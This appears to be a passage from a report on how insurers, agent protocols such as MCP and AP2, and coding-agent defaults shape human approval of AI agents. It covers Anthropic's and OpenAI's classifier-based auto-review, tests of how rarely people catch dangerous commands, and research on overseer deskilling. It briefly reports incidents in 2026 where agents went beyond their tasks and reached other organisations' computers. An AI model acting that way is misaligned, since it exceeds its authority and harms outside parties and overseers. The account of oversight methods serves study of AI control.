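Insurers publish little of the wording that would settle this question. The clearest public example comes from crime insurance and concerns fraud in general. Some crime policies require a company's employees to confirm any change of bank details by a separate call or email, and the company may lose its cover if they don't, according to Insurance Journal's *What to Know About Cyber-Enabled Fraud and How Insurance Can Help* (2026).

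Suppose a fraudster posing as a supplier emails a company's payment agent and asks it to send payments to a new account. If the agent changes the bank details by itself, the company has broken the condition. If a second agent phones the supplier to check, it is unclear whether that satisfies a clause that mentions employees. The broker WTW (2026) still considers a call to a known number the best way to verify such requests, and Lockton's *Reducing cyber claims severity* recommends mandatory calls and two approvals. But if banks one day offered an automatic check that caught more fraud, a company with this clause would still need an employee to make the calls until its insurer changed the wording. The condition covers only changes of bank details, so the company could let its agent make every other payment alone.

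Professional liability insurance may encourage companies to keep a human in the loop without requiring one. These policies traditionally cover mistakes by professionals. *Insurance When AI Agents Are the Decision-Makers* gives the example of an AI system that invents a detail in its notes on a medical consultation. If a doctor reads the notes and misses the error, the case is ordinary malpractice, and the policy should pay unless it has an AI exclusion. If the notes go straight into a prescription order, it is less clear that the policy applies. Stewarts' *When AI Goes Rogue* (2026) says that errors and omissions cover generally requires an alleged wrongful act by the company that operates the agent. A patient could allege that letting the system prescribe unattended was the wrongful act, but a hospital that wants to be sure of its cover still has a reason to keep a doctor in the process,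 even if the doctor no longer catches any errors.

Professional liability insurers are now addressing AI in policies that previously didn't mention it. Research by the broker Willis, cited by Rosanes, found that between January 2025 and January 2026 these insurers moved towards either explicit warranties about AI or absolute exclusions. An insurance warranty is usually a promise by the customer, and it could include a promise that a professional checks the AI's output.

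For the specialist products, insurers mostly test the AI system or its governance. Under Munich Re's aiSure, the insurer and the customer agree on a system's accuracy or error rate, and the policy pays if the system does worse. A reviewer who caught the errors would not change that measurement, so the policy gives the customer little reason to employ one. Armilla covers inaccurate output and underperformance, with limits of up to $25 million. Its head of AI policy, Phil Dawson, told TPI Media Group that the purpose of advanced AI is "to substantially replace human assistance and oversight". An insurer that required a person to approve every action would work against that purpose.

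AIUC insures companies for up to $50 million if their agents are certified against its own standard, AIUC-1. CSIS describes AIUC-1 as an auditable standard for safety and reliability, with third-party evaluations every quarter. CSIS's description doesn't cover how much a human approver would help an agent pass. Beazley's underwriters ask structured questions about AI governance as a condition of cover, and these could be about approvers, spending limits or both.

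A policy from the cyber insurer Cowbell, due on 1 January 2027, will cover losses when an agent exceeds its authority or acts "without required approval", according to National Law Review's *Affirmative AI Insurance Continues to Grow as AI Agents Create New Risks*. If the hotel required the clerk's approval for orders above $5,000 and the agent placed a $30,000 order without it, the hotel would seem to have a claim. A hotel that had never required approval could not claim on that ground, but it might argue that the agent had exceeded a spending limit. The policy therefore gives companies a reason to set rules for their agents, whether or not those rules involve a person.

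Some specialist policies could also make it harder to change how an agent is supervised during the year. Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* mentions products that cover only a "declared and scheduled" model used for its declared purpose. If the hotel declared an agent that drafts orders for a clerk to approve, it could lose cover by turning approval off before the next renewal. It would be less likely to lose cover by requiring a clerk's approval for an agent it had declared as autonomous.

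| Term | Effect | Favours |
|---|---|---|
| Blanket exclusion (ISO, Berkley, Hamilton) | No cover for AI losses, with or without an approver | Neither |
| Employees must confirm new bank details (some crime policies) | Cover at risk if an agent changes them alone | Supervision, for this one action |
| Cover for professional errors | Uncertain if no professional took part | Supervision |
| Silent coverage at a single price | A company that drops its approver saves the wages | Autonomy |
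| Payment if a system misses an agreed accuracy (Munich Re) | Same payment with or without a reviewer | Autonomy, slightly |
| Cover for acting without required approval (Cowbell) | Helps companies that set approval rules or other limits | Supervision, slightly |
| Certification against AIUC-1 | Cover only for agents that pass | Unclear |

Mondaq's *When AI Goes Off-Script* argues that insurers are beginning to distinguish AI under meaningful human oversight from fully autonomous systems, and suggests asking customers whether a named person is accountable for each system. But a manager could be accountable for an agent without approving anything it does. According to *AI agents are moving faster than human oversight* (Snape, 2026), Lockton warned in November 2026 that autonomous transactions could lead to different underwriting and pricing as human safeguards become less effective. Lockton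 is a broker, so it was predicting what other companies will charge. A surcharge on unsupervised payments would favour supervision. But if insurers decided that human approvers could no longer keep up, they might stop giving discounts for human approval and ask for automatic limits instead.

Insurers have one reason to want human approvers that their customers don't share. Kevin Kalinich of the broker Aon has said that insurers cannot afford a single AI provider's mistake that turns into 1,000 or 10,000 losses. If 10,000 hotels use the same model, a bad update could make all of their agents order the wrong cots in the same week, but all 10,000 clerks are unlikely to miss the error. No single hotel gains from having its clerk judge orders independently of other hotels' clerks, so only the insurer would pay for that independence. Clerks who approve everything unread would not catch the error,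 though, and a separate automatic check built on different software might catch it for less money.

### A map of what insurers claim to cover

*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed survey of the market. It pairs each of 55 threats, such as invented output or a hijacked agent, with each of 26 insurance items: 14 products and endorsements that expressly cover AI, six older lines such as cyber and crime insurance, and six exclusion regimes. For each of the 1,430 combinations, it records whether the insurer covers the threat, excludes it, leaves it unclear or has no public position.

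Three people independently coded every cell using the same evidence. They used language models to help find sources and check consistency. The coders settled disagreements by discussion and chose the more cautious code where doubt remained. They conclude that insurers are sorting AI risks by type, with one company concentrating on models whose accuracy declines over time and another on deepfakes. They consider the failure of a widely shared model the only risk in the survey that is new to insurance.

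The codes record what insurers say publicly, because customers' contracts are generally not available. If a product page mentions "hallucination", the cell counts as covered, even though the contract may contain conditions that rule out most claims. Leung and colleagues therefore treat their count of covered threats as an upper bound. Some threats also overlap heavily, so the figure of 55 partly depends on how finely security researchers divide them.

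The survey's design is the larger limit on what it can show about supervision and autonomy. It compares threats with insurance products, so an agent that waits for a clerk's approval falls in the same cell as one that acts alone. Showing how coverage differs between them would require a third dimension for the type of supervision, and probably access to the contracts.

### Has insurance worked as a regulator?

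CSIS calls insurance the most important de facto regulator of AI deployment in the United States and argues that it is regulating "by withdrawal". Many businesses refuse to deal with uninsured suppliers, so a company that cannot insure an activity often has to give it up. In 2012, for example, the United States and its European allies cut Iran's oil exports by denying tankers the liability insurance that nearly all major oil ports require.

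Withdrawing coverage in this way discourages the use of all AI agents, supervised or not. To favour either supervision or autonomy, insurers would have to set a standard and check that customers meet it, as they have done with fire safety. Fire insurers founded America's National Fire Protection Association in 1896, and its model codes still shape building law, partly because insurers grade how strictly each community enforces them. But it is much harder for an inspector to check whether a clerk reads the orders she approves than whether a building has sprinklers.

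Cyber insurance is a closer but discouraging precedent. In a 2025 study, the legal scholar Daniel Schwarcz and the cybersecurity scholar Josephine Wolff concluded that insurers had competed on price and breadth of cover and had done little to make customers more secure. Insurers set shallow security requirements and enforced them inconsistently. They also arguably helped finance the criminals by routinely reimbursing ransom payments.

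CSIS accepts this account and argues that insurers covering AI need better ways to verify what customers do. But in the same paper, CSIS also claims that cyber underwriters' demands determined how companies handled security in practice. That claim is hard to reconcile with Schwarcz and Wolff's account, and only theirs rests on a dedicated study of the market. The nonprofit Fathom sponsored the CSIS paper, which recommends Fathom's own proposal for licensed verification organisations, so the paper's case for more verification deserves some caution.

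If insurers treated AI agents like cyber risk, an application form might ask whether a person reviews the agent's actions, and a hotel would answer yes to get a lower premium. Nobody would check the answer until there was a claim. The insurer could then read the log, find that the hotel's clerk had approved the agent's action in two seconds, and dispute coverage. Until that happened to enough hotels, the question would keep clerks employed without getting them to read what they approved.

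There is little sign so far that exclusions have held back the use of agents. In the McKinsey survey, the share of large organisations scaling agents rose over roughly the year in which the exclusions spread. This is weak evidence, because many policies had not yet come up for renewal with the new clauses, and CSIS acknowledges that existing policies generally still cover AI. The insurance law scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey argued in May 2026 that fears about AI becoming uninsurable would prove "either exaggerated or unwarranted", partly because existing policies were already paying some claims. If they are right, the withdrawal of cover will matter less than the terms of new policies that address AI explicitly, where earlier ones did not mention it.

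### Annual renewal and missing loss data

Insurers can change policy terms much faster than the EU can replace a liability rule. Commercial policies usually run for a year, so an insurer can drop an outdated condition at the next renewal, and a customer who dislikes it can look for another insurer. Wording can also change across a whole market. ISO published its exclusions in July 2025, and about a year later insurers had more than 2,000 filings in force. In July 2019, Lloyd's of London told its member syndicates to state whether each policy covered or excluded cyber losses, and it phased the change in from January 2020.

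Customers and brokers are already pushing back on the broadest terms. John Doyle, chief executive of the broker Marsh, said a broad exclusion could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). Alana McMullin, a lawyer who works on insurance disputes, told Insurance Journal that aggressive exclusions could make policies less attractive to buyers. She expected some insurers to cover AI for a higher premium instead. Chubb, a large insurer, has advised against treating AI as a separate niche. Its *Insurance Purchasing in the Age of AI* describes AI as a multiplier of risks that insurers already cover.

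An insurer needs evidence before it relaxes a term, but early terms can prevent it from getting any. An insurer that excludes agents pays no claims on them, so it doesn't learn how often they fail. An insurer that requires human approval sees losses only from supervised agents, so it cannot tell whether unsupervised ones would do better. Under silent coverage, an insurer pays for losses from unsupervised agents but may not know it. In a 2025 survey of 144 participants in the Lloyd's market, the Lloyd's Market Association found that underwriters collect little data on customers' use of AI.

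A large insurer can also tell sooner than a small one whether a better agent reduces injuries. An insurer with 1,000 hotels like the one above, all using unsupervised agents, would expect 40 injuries a year. If a better agent halved the risk, the insurer would expect about 20 and could see the change within a year. An insurer with 20 such hotels would expect eight injuries in ten years with the old agent and four with the better one. That difference could easily be chance, and the hotels would have replaced their agents several times by then. Small insurers therefore have good reason to copy a standard clause, and the benefits that Kahan and Klausner found in standard contract terms would help keep it in use.

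ISO excluded digital losses from general liability policies in the 2000s and 2010s. Those exclusions lasted, but a separate cyber insurance market grew over about 20 years to cover the losses. A similar market for AI agents might develop faster, since specialist insurers already sell cover for them. But access is uneven. According to Rosanes, Trades Coverage found no standalone policy from a state-licensed insurer that would restore the coverage contractors lose to AI exclusions. A contractor without that option may have to choose between using an agent and having insurance.

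Specialist insurers could supply some of the missing evidence by covering both supervised and autonomous agents and comparing the claims. A shared record of incidents would help more. The AIUC report proposes a voluntary, anonymous database at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, modelled on the one American pilots use to report near misses. Schwarcz and Wolff, who are sceptical of insurers as regulators, want governments to make incident reporting mandatory and standardised. Either version would need to record whether a person had approved the agent's action, and how many similar actions went well with and without approval. Otherwise insurers could learn how often agents cause losses, but not how much difference human approval makes.

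## Protocol and product defaults, and how users change them

Software that the hotel did not write also helps determine whether anyone sees its order for 100 cots before it goes out. The purchasing agent reaches the supplier's ordering system through an agent protocol, a shared technical specification for how agents call tools, communicate with other agents or make payments. The protocol's designers can require human approval, rule it out or leave the decision to others. The company that sells the agent then chooses a default, and the hotel may never change it.

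### Human approval in the Model Context Protocol

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic published in November 2024, lets an agent discover and use outside tools. If the supplier offers an ordering tool over MCP, the hotel's agent can find it and place an order. The specification describes tools as "model-controlled", meaning the AI model decides when to use them.

The same page recommends "a human in the loop with the ability to deny tool invocations". This wording appears in the first version (Model Context Protocol, 2024) and in the versions of November 2025 (Model Context Protocol, 2025) and July 2026 (Model Context Protocol, 2026). A clerk who only watches the agent and can block a call would satisfy this recommendation, although she would be on the loop rather than in it. The specification also recommends confirmation prompts, which would put her in the loop.

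The original sentence uses "SHOULD", in capitals. In internet specifications, MUST conventionally marks a requirement, while SHOULD marks a recommendation that developers may set aside for a good reason. The current Model Context Protocol has many requirements. For example, the supplier's server must validate what the agent sends and limit how often it calls. Human approval, however, is only a recommendation, and the protocol "does not mandate any specific user interaction model".

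The supplier could not easily enforce the recommendation either. A tool call contains the name of the tool and the details of the order, but it doesn't have to include evidence that a clerk approved the order. If the hotel turned off its approval prompt, the supplier's system would still accept its orders.

The hotel could restore human approval just as quietly. *The Human Gate* (Wang, 2026) describes a gateway that sits between agents and MCP tools, holds the calls a company selects and creates an approval request for each. Wang's employer, TrueFoundry, sells this gateway, but the design shows that a company can add a human approver without changing the protocol or the supplier's system.

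Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google announced in April 2025, covers conversations between agents, as when the hotel's agent asks a supplier's sales agent for a quote. An A2A task can have the status "input-required", meaning the sales agent has paused until it gets more information. The hotel's software can pass the question to the clerk or answer it automatically, so A2A allows a human decision but does not require one.

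### Who signs what in the Agent Payments Protocol

Payments need stronger proof, because the bank and the merchant want to know that the customer agreed. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) provides it through "mandates", digitally signed records that no one can alter without detection. More than 60 firms, including Mastercard, American Express and PayPal, supported the launch, according to PYMNTS's *Google Unveils a Payment Protocol for AI-Driven Commerce*.

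AP2 distinguishes purchases made with the human present from those made with the human not present. The steps below describe a purchase with the human present. The first steps come from AP2's *Life of a Transaction*, which describes the 2025 version, and the later ones from Eco's *AP2 Agent Payments Protocol explained*, which covers version 0.2.

1. The customer connects a shopping agent to a digital wallet and tells the agent what to buy.
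2. The agent puts together a cart with a merchant. The merchant signs the final cart and so commits itself to deliver those items.
3. A "trusted surface", which is a screen that no AI agent controls, shows the customer the purchase and collects the customer's signature.
4. The wallet provider checks the signed payment mandate and gives the agent a credential to pay with.
5. The agent sends this credential and a checkout mandate to the merchant, who checks that the cart is the one it created and starts the payment.
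6. The merchant's side issues one receipt for the checkout and one for the payment.

The mandates and receipts remain as evidence in case of a dispute. If the customer complains about the size of the shoes, the merchant can show that the customer signed for that size.

If the customer will not be present for the purchase, they sign in advance. Worldline's *Agent Payments Protocol AP2* gives the example of a customer who wants a limited-edition pair of sneakers on release day for less than €250. The customer signs an "intent mandate" with these conditions. When the shop releases the sneakers, the agent creates the cart and payment mandates itself and buys the pair. The record shows which limits the customer set, but not that the customer saw this purchase. If the mandate did not mention a size and the agent bought the wrong one, the record would probably help the shop more than the customer.

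One protocol can therefore support both human approval and autonomous operation within limits. A shop and a wallet that support both kinds of purchase can move between them without new technology, so switching should be easy. It would be harder if they had built only one. For instance, OpenAI's *Notes de version* (2026) says that its shopping feature, ChatGPT Wallet, has the user review the merchant, items and total, then authorise each purchase with a fingerprint or face scan. Someone who wanted to buy the sneakers at midnight would have to be awake to approve the purchase, or use another wallet.

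The sneaker sale also shows how autonomous purchases could spread without any rule favouring them. If other buyers' agents pay within a second of the release, a customer who wants to look at the cart first will find the shoes sold out. The customer therefore gains from autonomy because other buyers have it, as with the gain from matching in the earlier worked example, except that here the other buyers are rivals. A customer buying a mattress that is always in stock loses almost nothing by waiting to approve the purchase.

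### How two coding agents moved away from human approval

Protocols leave product developers to decide when a person must approve an agent's actions. Coding agents have the best-documented defaults. They edit a programmer's files and run commands on the programmer's computer. A wrong command can delete work or publish a password, so developers had to decide early when to require approval.

Claude Code originally asked the user for permission before every file change and shell command (Anthropic, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, 2026). Auto mode replaces most of these prompts with a classifier, a second AI model that reviews actions before they run and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. A programmer who watches an auto mode session is on the loop. If she leaves, the session is autonomous, with the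 classifier still checking its actions.

OpenAI's Codex started from a different default. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex edits files and runs commands inside the project folder without asking, and the operating system blocks changes outside it. Codex needs approval to work outside the folder or use the network. With an option called Auto-review, a separate agent, rather than the user, decides on these requests.

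| Date in 2026 | Product | Change | Who approves by default afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 March | Claude Code | Auto mode becomes an option on one plan | The user |
| Late April | Codex | Auto-review becomes an option | The user, for actions outside the sandbox |
| 10 July | Claude Code | Auto mode becomes an option for everyone | The user |
| 14 August | Claude Code | Auto mode becomes the default on the Pro, Max and Team plans | A classifier |
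| 20 August | Codex | OpenAI removes a setting that asked before most commands | The user, for actions outside the sandbox |
| By 24 November | Claude Code | Auto mode is the default on every plan in the terminal and the VS Code editor | A classifier |

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates how much human work auto-review removes. In a snapshot of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox, where Codex may act freely. Without auto-review, each of the other 720 would have interrupted a person. Auto-review approved 713 of them and denied seven, and Codex stopped to ask the user in only three cases. If a person needs 30 seconds per request, this reduces the time spent on requests from six hours to a minute and a half.

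Human approval had been Claude Code's default since the product's launch, but Anthropic replaced it less than five months after auto mode first appeared. Anthropic also stopped charging subscribers for the extra computation that the classifier uses. This is a small example of sellers paying part of their customers' switching costs, as Liebowitz and Margolis expect.

### What Anthropic's usage data show

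Many users had abandoned manual approval before Anthropic dropped it as the default. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) examined how much freedom people gave the agent before that change. Anthropic analysed millions of interactions in Claude Code and through its public API, using a tool designed to protect users' privacy.

New users let Claude Code run a whole session without approval about 20% of the time, as The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports. Among users with at least 750 sessions, the share was above 40%, according to jc-aiwiki's *Measuring agent autonomy*, a set of notes on the study. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions. A turn is the work the agent does after one instruction.

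These two trends fit together if experienced programmers stop approving each step and instead watch for trouble, which would move them from in the loop to on the loop. The data cannot confirm this, because although an interruption shows that the programmer was watching, a turn without one could mean either that she was satisfied or that she wasn't watching.

The rise from 20% to 40% also has several possible causes. Anthropic notes that users may have been adjusting the product to preferences they already had, since manual approval was on by default. The sample for this comparison included only people who signed up after 19 September 2025. People who disliked the agent probably quit long before their 750th session, so the experienced group would contain more enthusiasts even if nobody had changed their mind.

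The median turn in the study lasted about 45 seconds, while the longest turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. The programmer is usually still at her desk during a 45-second turn, so running without prompts reduces supervision less than it would overnight.

By June 2026 Anthropic had further evidence that users were avoiding the prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt. It also reports that a quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips nearly all permission checks. The default still had some influence, because the other three quarters of sessions did not start in that mode.

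All of this concerns one company's customers and mostly one product. Programmers can often undo an agent's mistakes because version control software keeps earlier copies of their files. They also know how to change settings. People in other jobs, such as hotel clerks, may have neither advantage.

### Approval rates of 93% and 97%

People often cite two Anthropic figures as evidence that human approval has become a formality. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93% of permission prompts, and the August announcement of the new default gives 97%. Neither post gives the number of prompts or the period its figure covers, so the difference does not show that users became less careful.

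A high approval rate does not prove that users are careless. If 98 of every 100 commands are harmless, a programmer who reads each one attentively will approve 98%. Anthropic acknowledges that most prompts probably concern safe, routine commands. It also reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents before starting work, so people evidently do use their veto when they are asked rarely and about the direction of the work.

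To find out whether people notice dangerous commands, Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers to join a coding study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. At some point in each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected it in 143 cases (13.6%), and their rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

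People and the classifier together would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the classifier alone. These numbers suggest that someone who clicks through prompts all day adds almost nothing to an automatic check. But the testers worked in an artificial environment with none of their own files at risk, and programmers protecting their own work might have caught more. The announcement doesn't report how often auto mode blocked harmless commands in this test. In an earlier post, Anthropic reported that the classifier missed 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone too far, and called auto mode "arguably a regression" for someone who reviews every action carefully.

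Evidence from real use supports the test's finding but is weaker. Among sessions from May and June 2026 flagged by Anthropic's safety systems, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. An AI model graded the harm. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

If Anthropic's results hold up, the move away from approval prompts was an improvement for most users, and manual approval was not locked in even though it had been the default from the start. Automatic approval could still become locked in. Thousands of programmers now depend on the same classifier, so an attacker who finds a command it misses can use that command against all of them. Insurers have the same worry about 10,000 hotels using one model. Human review might then be better again, at least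 for the most dangerous commands.

### Permissions after the incidents of summer 2026

Between July and September 2026, AI companies disclosed several incidents in which their agents had gone beyond their assigned tasks and reached other organisations' computers. Most happened during the companies' own testing and training, so customers' permission settings were not the direct cause. Still, outside shocks like these could have brought human approval back.

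There is little sign that they did. Anthropic announced its automated default on 7 August, in the middle of this period, and said in October that auto mode would also become the default in most of its other apps for Pro, Max and Team customers. By late November, according to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, the main exception for interactive sessions was organisations with a special configuration for American health data, whose sessions still started with manual approval.

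In August, OpenAI made Codex ask for approval less often in some cases and more often in others. Crosley (2026), in *Codex untrusted Approval Policy Retired*, describes the removal of a setting called "untrusted", under which Codex asked before any command that could change something, even inside the project folder. Under the replacement, Codex asks only before going beyond its sandbox. But in projects that the user has marked as untrusted, Codex now asks before every command that no rule allows.

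Later that month, OpenAI also closed a gap in the sandbox. On Linux and Windows, Codex could open some files when the software could not determine whether it was allowed to. Codex now blocks access in those cases, according to Vaughan (2026), in *Codex CLI Permission Hardening*. Earlier in August, a new option had made it easier to hand approvals to the automatic reviewer for a whole session (Vaughan (2026), in *Codex CLI v0.147.0*).

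Claude Code's release notes for 30 October to 10 November show a similar mixture. Anthropic (2026) added a setting that keeps Claude's file-editing tools inside the working folders in every mode, and a confirmation prompt before a command sends the user's email address over the network. But it also raised from 10 to 20 the number of messages a desktop session can send to the user's other sessions before it has to wait for the user to type.

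Both companies tightened some technical limits on what agents can reach while reducing the number of decisions that go to a person. None of these product announcements mentions the incidents, and the changes may have had other causes, since software companies routinely fix gaps in sandboxes. It is too early to tell whether the caution will last, because the stricter sandbox is only about three months old, and there was no general return to human approval.

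### Could users and companies go back?

These defaults do not lock in an individual programmer. She can switch Claude Code from auto mode to manual by pressing Shift+Tab, and an administrator can turn auto mode off for a whole company. If Anthropic found a serious flaw in the classifier, it could make manual approval the default again in the next release. The old default clearly did not lock users in either, since so many of them left it.

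But the usage data only show people moving away from manual approval. Turning off a prompt saves effort immediately, while turning it back on means more interruptions now to reduce the risk of something that may never happen. Experiments in other settings also suggest that many people keep the default they are given. That users readily gave up manual approval is therefore weak evidence that they would give up auto mode if it became the worse choice. The August announcement came a week before the new default took effect, so it could not include data on how many users switched back.

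The product also makes it slightly easier to switch into auto mode than out of it. When Claude Code asks for approval of a shell command in manual mode, users can approve the command and switch to auto mode in the same answer. It may also ask users who had chosen another default whether they want to change it. Users see a notice the first time they are in auto mode, but after that they have to remember the key combination to switch out.

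Companies that reorganise their work around unattended agents would find it harder to return to approving each command. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) explains that reviewing every command becomes the bottleneck once sessions last for hours or run in parallel. The self-driving vehicle company Nuro runs research agents overnight, and its engineers review the finished code in the morning. If Nuro went back to approving each command, an agent that asked its first question at 11 p.m. might wait until 8 a.m. for an answer. Nuro would have to pay a night shift or give up the overnight runs.

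Adobe has a similar system that builds and checks web pages for more than 90 countries. Engineers again supervise the agents by reviewing the result before the code goes live, rather than approving each command. Like the mixed firm in the worked example, a company that keeps this final check should find it cheaper to return to closer supervision. Both examples come from Anthropic's own marketing, so they are better evidence that such systems are possible than that they are typical.

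Automated scripts create another obstacle because nobody is present to answer a prompt. Since a recent version of Claude Code, runs without a user start in manual mode unless someone sets another mode, and the software denies any action that needs approval unless it was approved some other way. This default is cautious, but a company whose scripts stop working will probably add a rule that allows the action. To have a person decide instead, the company would need something like the gateway Wang describes and someone to answer the requests.

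Users also depend on the provider to keep the supervised option available. After OpenAI retired the "untrusted" setting, Codex would not start for anyone who still had it in a configuration file. Crosley found no direct replacement for people who wanted Codex to edit files freely but ask before running commands. They can write rules for particular commands, though OpenAI documents those rules for commands outside the sandbox. They can also mark the whole project as untrusted, but Codex then ignores the project's own settings as well. The change made a form of human approval harder to get at a time when the companies' own figures suggested that few people were using such approval well.

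A provider could also keep users from choosing autonomous operation. ChatGPT Wallet's users cannot waive the fingerprint or face scan, however reliable its purchases become, and programmers cannot turn on auto mode if their company has disabled it. The strength of this lock-in depends on how hard it is for users to leave the provider or employer. A shopper can add a card to another wallet in a few minutes, while a company with hundreds of scripts written for one coding agent would need much longer to switch to another.

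## Experiments and workplace studies on the cost of restoring human supervision

Suppose the invoice company has let its agent pay suppliers without approval for two years, and now wants its approvers back after a run of forged bank details. Changing the setting takes a minute, but somebody has to decide to do it, and the company needs people who can recognize a forged invoice and will still be reading carefully at the thousandth invoice.

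### Defaults in experiments and in companies

A company may never decide whether to restore human supervision, because people tend to stay with whatever takes effect if they do nothing. *When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) pooled 58 studies with 73,675 participants and found that making an option the default shifted choices towards it by an average of 0.68 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.83). The researchers explain in *Defaults Are Not the Same by Default*, published in Behavioral Scientist, that this means people choosing between two options pick the preselected one 27% more often.

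The studies' results vary widely. Most found that people were more likely to choose an option when it was the default, several found no significant effect, and two found that people were less likely to choose it. The effect was stronger in consumer choices and weaker in environmental ones. It was also stronger when people saw the default as a recommendation or as something they already had.

*The Limits of Defaults* (2021) cites two of the best-known results on defaults. In a study of organ donation, 82% of participants chose to donate when donating was the default and 42% when it was not. In the other, 86% of new employees joined a retirement plan when their employer had preselected it and 50% when they had to sign up. The paper also reports that recent research has found smaller and less consistent effects.

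The donation study also had a group with no default, whose members had to choose, and 79% of them chose to donate. The default of not donating therefore moved people much further from what they would otherwise have chosen than the default of donating did. A software company could run the same test on its customers. If most administrators who had to choose picked human approval, but few restored it when autonomous operation was the default, the difference would be due to the default.

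These results may not carry over to companies. Someone choosing a retirement plan decides alone, usually once, and may not see the consequences for decades. A company that employs approvers sees their wages in its accounts every month and pays managers to question such costs, so a default that favours human approval should weaken over time. Managers have less reason to revisit a default that favours autonomous operation, because its cost may show up only when a large fraud succeeds.

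Any default could be stronger in companies than among consumers for other reasons too. A change may need the agreement of the finance director, the IT department and the auditors, and any of them can block it. An auditor may also treat the vendor's setting as a recommendation and ask why the company departed from it. The average of 0.68 is therefore a poor guide to how many companies would keep an agent's default settings. How often people face the choice probably matters as well, since many programmers bypassed Claude Code's approval prompts, which kept interrupting them.

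### Why approvers miss errors

Human approvers may not catch many errors even after they are brought back. Mitchell and colleagues describe two reasons that are easy to confuse: automation bias, which is relying too much on the system, and approval fatigue, which comes from answering too many prompts. An approver with automation bias can miss a forged invoice first thing in the morning because the agent has marked it as checked, while a fatigued approver might catch it then but miss it at four in the afternoon.

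Fatigue seems to have been the smaller problem in Anthropic's test on dangerous commands. Even if the testers had stayed as alert as they were early in a session, they would still have let through about five in six dangerous commands. But an approver who is responsible for the company's money may read more closely.

People also check the wrong thing. In research that Mitchell and colleagues review, experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a faithful description of what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. Other users took fluent writing or citations as a sign of accuracy. In the accounts department, an approver might read the agent's note that the bank details match the supplier's record without opening the record. Even if she is paying attention, her approval then adds nothing to the agent's own check.

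Mitchell and colleagues suggest that reviewers counter automation bias by writing down their own judgement before they see the agent's. An approver would look at the invoice and the supplier's record, then enter "pay" or "query" before seeing what the agent proposed. They suggest reducing fatigue through breaks, rotation between tasks, and grouping related actions so that a person makes one considered decision instead of thirty quick ones. Writing down a judgement first slows each review, while grouping actions reduces the number of reviews, so a company that wants to do both has to be selective about what it sends to a person.

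Planted errors, which Mitchell and colleagues call canaries, can show whether approvers reject few requests because they are careless or because the agent is good. If a company slips 50 forged invoices a year into the queue and the approver stops 40, her review is useful, but if she stops seven, she is about as effective as Anthropic's testers. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that this monitoring is workplace surveillance and that people may start aiming to score well on it. An approver who knows about the canaries could learn to recognise them and approve the rest without checking them.

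Such tests matter most where a law or contract requires a reviewer, because the company has to keep one even if she stops only seven. If nobody tests her work, the company has a strong incentive to cut the time she gets for each invoice, so the requirement can survive as a formality. Canary results could justify repealing the rule or limiting how many invoices one person may approve in a day.

### Does overseeing agents degrade the overseer?

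Mitchell and colleagues go further and argue in a position paper that "oversight degrades the overseer". They draw on other people's research and report no experiment of their own.

In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described what she called the irony of automation. The more a machine does, the less its operator practises, and the less prepared she is to take over in the rare case where it fails. Mitchell and colleagues apply this to AI agents. They argue that an overseer needs to know the work, keep track of what the agent is doing and think critically about it, and that long use of automated systems weakens all three abilities. The overseer then approves more while understanding less, which leaves her even further removed from the work.

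AI agents add a feedback loop that Bainbridge did not have to consider, because developers often train them on people's approval. If tired overseers approve whatever is short, confident and easy to skim, training could push agents to produce more of it, which would make errors harder to see. This can happen without anyone intending it whenever a developer treats approval as evidence that the work was good.

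Mitchell and colleagues answer several objections. The most serious is that people will adapt to agents, as they learned how far to trust search engines. They reply that a search engine returns a document for the user to judge, while an agent asks the user to authorise an action in the middle of a plan she has to keep in her head. They also cite users' own reports of fading attention and a study of brain activity in people who wrote essays with a language model. Their reply shows that supervising an agent is harder than judging search results, but not that people get worse at it over the years, and self-reports and essay writing are only indirect evidence about work in an accounts department.

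The argument also combines two claims that have different consequences for lock-in. The first is that people lose skill when an agent does the work, which makes autonomous operation harder to leave. The second is that people lose skill even while they supervise. If so, a company that keeps its approvers still loses the ability to check the work, and its supervision could decay without anyone removing it. However, an approver who opens every supplier's record is still practising, so the second claim should depend on how approvers do the job. The best measurements of what happens to skilled people who work with AI come from medicine.

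### Colonoscopies before and after AI

During a colonoscopy, a doctor looks for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. A standard measure of quality is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one. Software can now mark suspicious spots on the screen as the camera moves.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced AI software at the end of 2021. From then on, the examination date determined whether the software was on. The researchers compared 795 unassisted colonoscopies from the three months before the change with 648 unassisted ones from the three months after it. The 19 doctors had 27.6 years of experience on average, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

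The adenoma detection rate fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), so chance alone is an unlikely explanation. After adjustment for patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31% lower than before.

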